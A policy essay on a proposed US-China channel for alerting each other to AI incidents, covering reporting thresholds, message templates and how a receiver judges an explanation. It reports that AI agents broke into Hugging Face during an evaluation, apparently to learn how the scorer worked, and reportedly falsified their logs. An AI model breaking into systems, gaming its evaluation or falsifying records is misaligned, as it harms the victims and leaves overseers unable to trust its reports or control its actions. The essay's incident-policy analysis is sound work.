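China and the United States agreed during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* welcomed the agreement as a promise to end a two-year freeze in direct official contact on AI safety.

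On 20 September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. AI came up during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Leaving out export controls, which had divided the delegations at Geneva in 2024, removed an obvious cause of deadlock, but it also excluded the concession Beijing probably wanted most.

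The governments announced their agreement within a week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts in English, and they match almost clause for clause, so officials probably negotiated the wording together. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government promised it "in November 2026". Neither passage defines an incident, names an office to run the channel or gives a date for opening it.

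The two sides did not need the same reason for agreeing. Before the summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP almost the opposite, that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve such talks (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

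On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described the channel as a way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. The September sentences do not use the word "serious", so his description may be the closest thing to a public threshold so far.

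It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. VOA had reported that the next round was likely around or during that summit, so the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. But no report of a separate meeting of officials, or text from one, seems to have appeared by late November. The Board of Trade, which the two governments also set up in 2026, has a clearer public record. China's commerce ministry announced that the board had met by video on 13 November and that its agricultural working group would meet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

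### Two names for the same technology

The White House said the leaders had agreed on "super intelligence", but Beijing kept "artificial intelligence" in its own text. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", which falls well short of adopting it.

The disagreement did no harm because both governments evidently use the two terms for the same technology, but it could cause problems later if someone took the American term literally. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. By that definition, a break-in by one of today's agents would not be an "SI incident", and an official could use this as an excuse not to report it. A note confirming that both terms cover the same systems would prevent this.

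Using the same phrase to mean different things can be worse than using different phrases. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit. Both claimed "stability", but she found that they meant different things by it, and called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity". Each leader could take home the version he liked, but that ambiguity would not help an officer reading an alert.

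The September texts may have the same problem with the word "incident", which both governments use without defining. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, asked AFP whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A Chinese official might also count a flood of AI-generated political rumours, which few American officials would think to report.

One remedy is to agree on names for the risks without agreeing on policy or sharing technology. The glossaries from the Brookings-Tsinghua talks are a start, and the OSCE's members have shown that states can exchange definitions without accepting each other's. But a glossary only helps the receiver understand a message. The governments also need a common list of the events that call for one, so that the sender knows whether to write.

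### A company notices, and its government finds out

An alert would normally begin with a company discovering that its agent had done something it should not have, which can take days. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report from that August. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

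If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing could have known about the break-in days before anyone in Washington did. A channel that carried only warnings would have carried nothing during those days. The victim's government must also be able to ask, "Is this yours?", and the other government needs a way to put that question to its companies quickly. Bessent spoke only of alerts, but the September sentences don't rule out questions.

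Some developers may never learn of an incident involving their model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what its agents do, but DeepSeek publishes its model weights, so anyone can run a copy that the company cannot monitor. If a user in Brazil ran a copy and it entered an American hospital's network, the Chinese government might honestly have nothing to report.

Once a company knows of an incident, it has to tell its government. Paul Triolo told VOA that the United States and China would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Parts of such systems exist. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. A report filed with the state two weeks later would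 not help a US diplomat who had to answer Beijing that night. China issued rules in 2025 that require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Under those rules, Beijing would learn quickly about an intruder in a Chinese network, but not necessarily about a Chinese company's AI agent in a foreign one.

Companies also have reasons to delay reporting, because a report gives evidence to regulators and to anyone who might sue. Aviation authorities often deal with this by promising not to punish people who promptly report their own mistakes. Either government could write a similar rule for AI companies without the other's permission.

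### Officials decide whether it is serious enough

Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the U.S. and Chinese governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel. Among experts, Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent is a likely trigger, while Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

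If an American AI agent entered a Chinese health data portal like the breached Australian one without damaging anything, the United States would have to report it under Triolo's trigger but not under Chan's. Yet Chinese officials who found the intruder would have good reason to suspect espionage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents from one country enter systems in the other without permission 200 times a year. Five intrusions cause serious harm, four look enough like an attack to start a crisis, and only one does both. Triolo's trigger would then produce 200 notices, 192 of them about intrusions that neither caused serious harm nor looked like an attack, and the officers receiving them might stop reading carefully. Chan's would produce five notices and miss three of the four intrusions that could start a crisis.

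A threshold closer to Bessent's stated purpose would cover any event that the other government could mistake for an attack. An agent in a power grid, a ministry or a military network would qualify even if everything still worked, but one in an online shop would not. If 20 of the 200 intrusions involved such systems, including all four dangerous ones, the officers would receive a notice every two or three weeks. The other 180 could go into a quarterly summary. The governments would have to agree on which kinds of system are sensitive, and they would want to keep the categories broad, since a rival could learn from a precise list where to look.

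Any threshold will also burden one side more than the other. The intrusions that became public in the summer of 2026 mostly involved American companies' agents, so a low threshold might at first have the United States reporting incidents far more often than China. American officials could reasonably ask whether Chinese agents behave better or Chinese companies just publish less about incidents.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. The channel would cover only some of these attacks, because a government can warn its rival about criminals using AI but will not report an attack it ordered itself. Sisson also told VOA that word of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. The channel would therefore need at least two levels of urgency, with a rule for moving from one to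 the other.

### Someone sends a message

Wu also asked who would sit at each end of the channel. Bessent negotiated it, but neither government has said publicly which department will run it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an arrangement that combines the ability to evaluate models with authority over national security and diplomacy. In the United States, for example, CAISI can test a model but cannot speak for the president. MacCarthy and Schonander want delegations to the dialogue to pair senior officials with technical experts, and an incident desk would need the same pairing around the clock.

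Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff for the channel, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. They could work much faster if their superiors approved a template for the first message in advance. The template might cover the time of the incident, the kind of network involved, whether the agent was still running, whether the government had ordered the intrusion, and when to expect the next message. A duty officer could fill in everything without a meeting except whether the government had ordered the intrusion, and "not yet known" should be an acceptable entry there.

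A permanent office would also make the channel less dependent on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, but Trump has two years left in office.

The governments may also have to decide which of two lines to use for an incident. In September they agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The article described China's one-page statement as light on details. If a civilian company's AI agent entered a naval logistics system, the incident would belong on the AI channel because of its cause and on the military channel because of its target. If the Americans used one line while the Chinese watched the other, a message could be missed even though both sides had followed their instructions.

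The sender must then decide what to leave out. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. The short form above omits the company and the flaw the agent used. Some sensitive information may also belong to other countries. If an American agent passed through an Australian government system on its way to a Chinese one, a full account to Beijing would expose a weakness in an ally's defences. Washington would need either Canberra's consent or a standing practice of omitting the route.

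### The receiver decides whether to believe it

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, considers a hotline a step in the right direction. But he thinks it is unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country.

The agent's own records, though the obvious evidence, may be unreliable. The agents that broke into Hugging Face reportedly falsified logs, so an American official could unknowingly send Beijing a false record. Records the agent cannot access, such as those kept by the company that hosts its computers, would be more convincing.

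The true explanation for an incident may also sound ridiculous. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in and reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked. A Chinese general might be told that nobody had attacked his network, and that some software had broken in to find out how it would be marked. He would be much more likely to believe this if his engineers had seen something similar.

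The receiving state can check some claims as events unfold. If Washington announces that the company will shut the agent down at two o'clock, Chinese engineers can see whether its traffic stops then. An attacker gives up something by stopping early, so the shutdown is at least modest evidence of good faith. It would not prove that the intrusion was an accident, since an attacker can stop too. A forgotten copy might keep running, as in the power-grid scenario, so the sender should say how sure it is that it has found every copy.

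Neither government has published a deadline for replies or said what a reply would mean. Christian Ruhl's idea of letting an officer acknowledge a message without formally replying would suit this channel. Without such a rule, the sender might take silence for rejection when the receiving officer is only waiting for permission to reply.

### Where to begin

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. He believes the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to think it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

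If McGuire is right, a long negotiation over thresholds could easily fail. Triolo's sequence partly avoids this problem because it starts with reporting requirements that each country can impose at home. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with what he calls "the low-hanging fruit", a discussion between the governments about how each sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do within its own system to reduce them.

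These suggestions are compatible, but Bresnick's conversation would be more useful if it were about particular events. Each delegation could imagine that the victims of the Hugging Face and Australian incidents had been in its own country, and write the notices it would have wanted to receive. Comparing the drafts would show whether the two sides disagreed about the threshold, contents or timing. Both incidents are already public, so neither side would have to reveal a new one.

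The exercise would probably also show that the missing items differ in how much agreement they require.

| Missing item | What the governments would have to share |
|---|---|
| Contact offices, hours and languages | An operating rule, for which almost any choice will do if both sides know it |
| Companies' duty to report | Nothing, since each government can legislate alone |
| Threshold for an alert | An operating rule, based on a rough idea of what could look like an attack |
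| Contents of a message | An operating rule, and enough trust in the channel to risk some exposure |
| Receipt and reply | An operating rule |
| Belief in an explanation | A narrow risk belief, that agents sometimes do such things without orders |

Most of the missing items are operating rules. Both governments also need the narrow belief in the last row, because an official who thinks that agents only do what their owners tell them will take every accidental intrusion for an attack. The public incidents of 2026 have probably made that belief easier for both governments to hold. They do not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is, or whether AI will ever escape human control altogether.

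Political values would become an obstacle if either government wanted to count political speech as an incident. Beijing might want alerts about AI-generated rumours that threaten public order, and Washington would have trouble policing such speech for China's benefit. The two governments can avoid this dispute by limiting the first list of incidents to intrusions and physical damage.

Operating rules can still be hard to agree on, since a government that wants flexibility may prefer vague ones. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December. They could announce the two offices that will answer the line without changing their views on AI or on each other.
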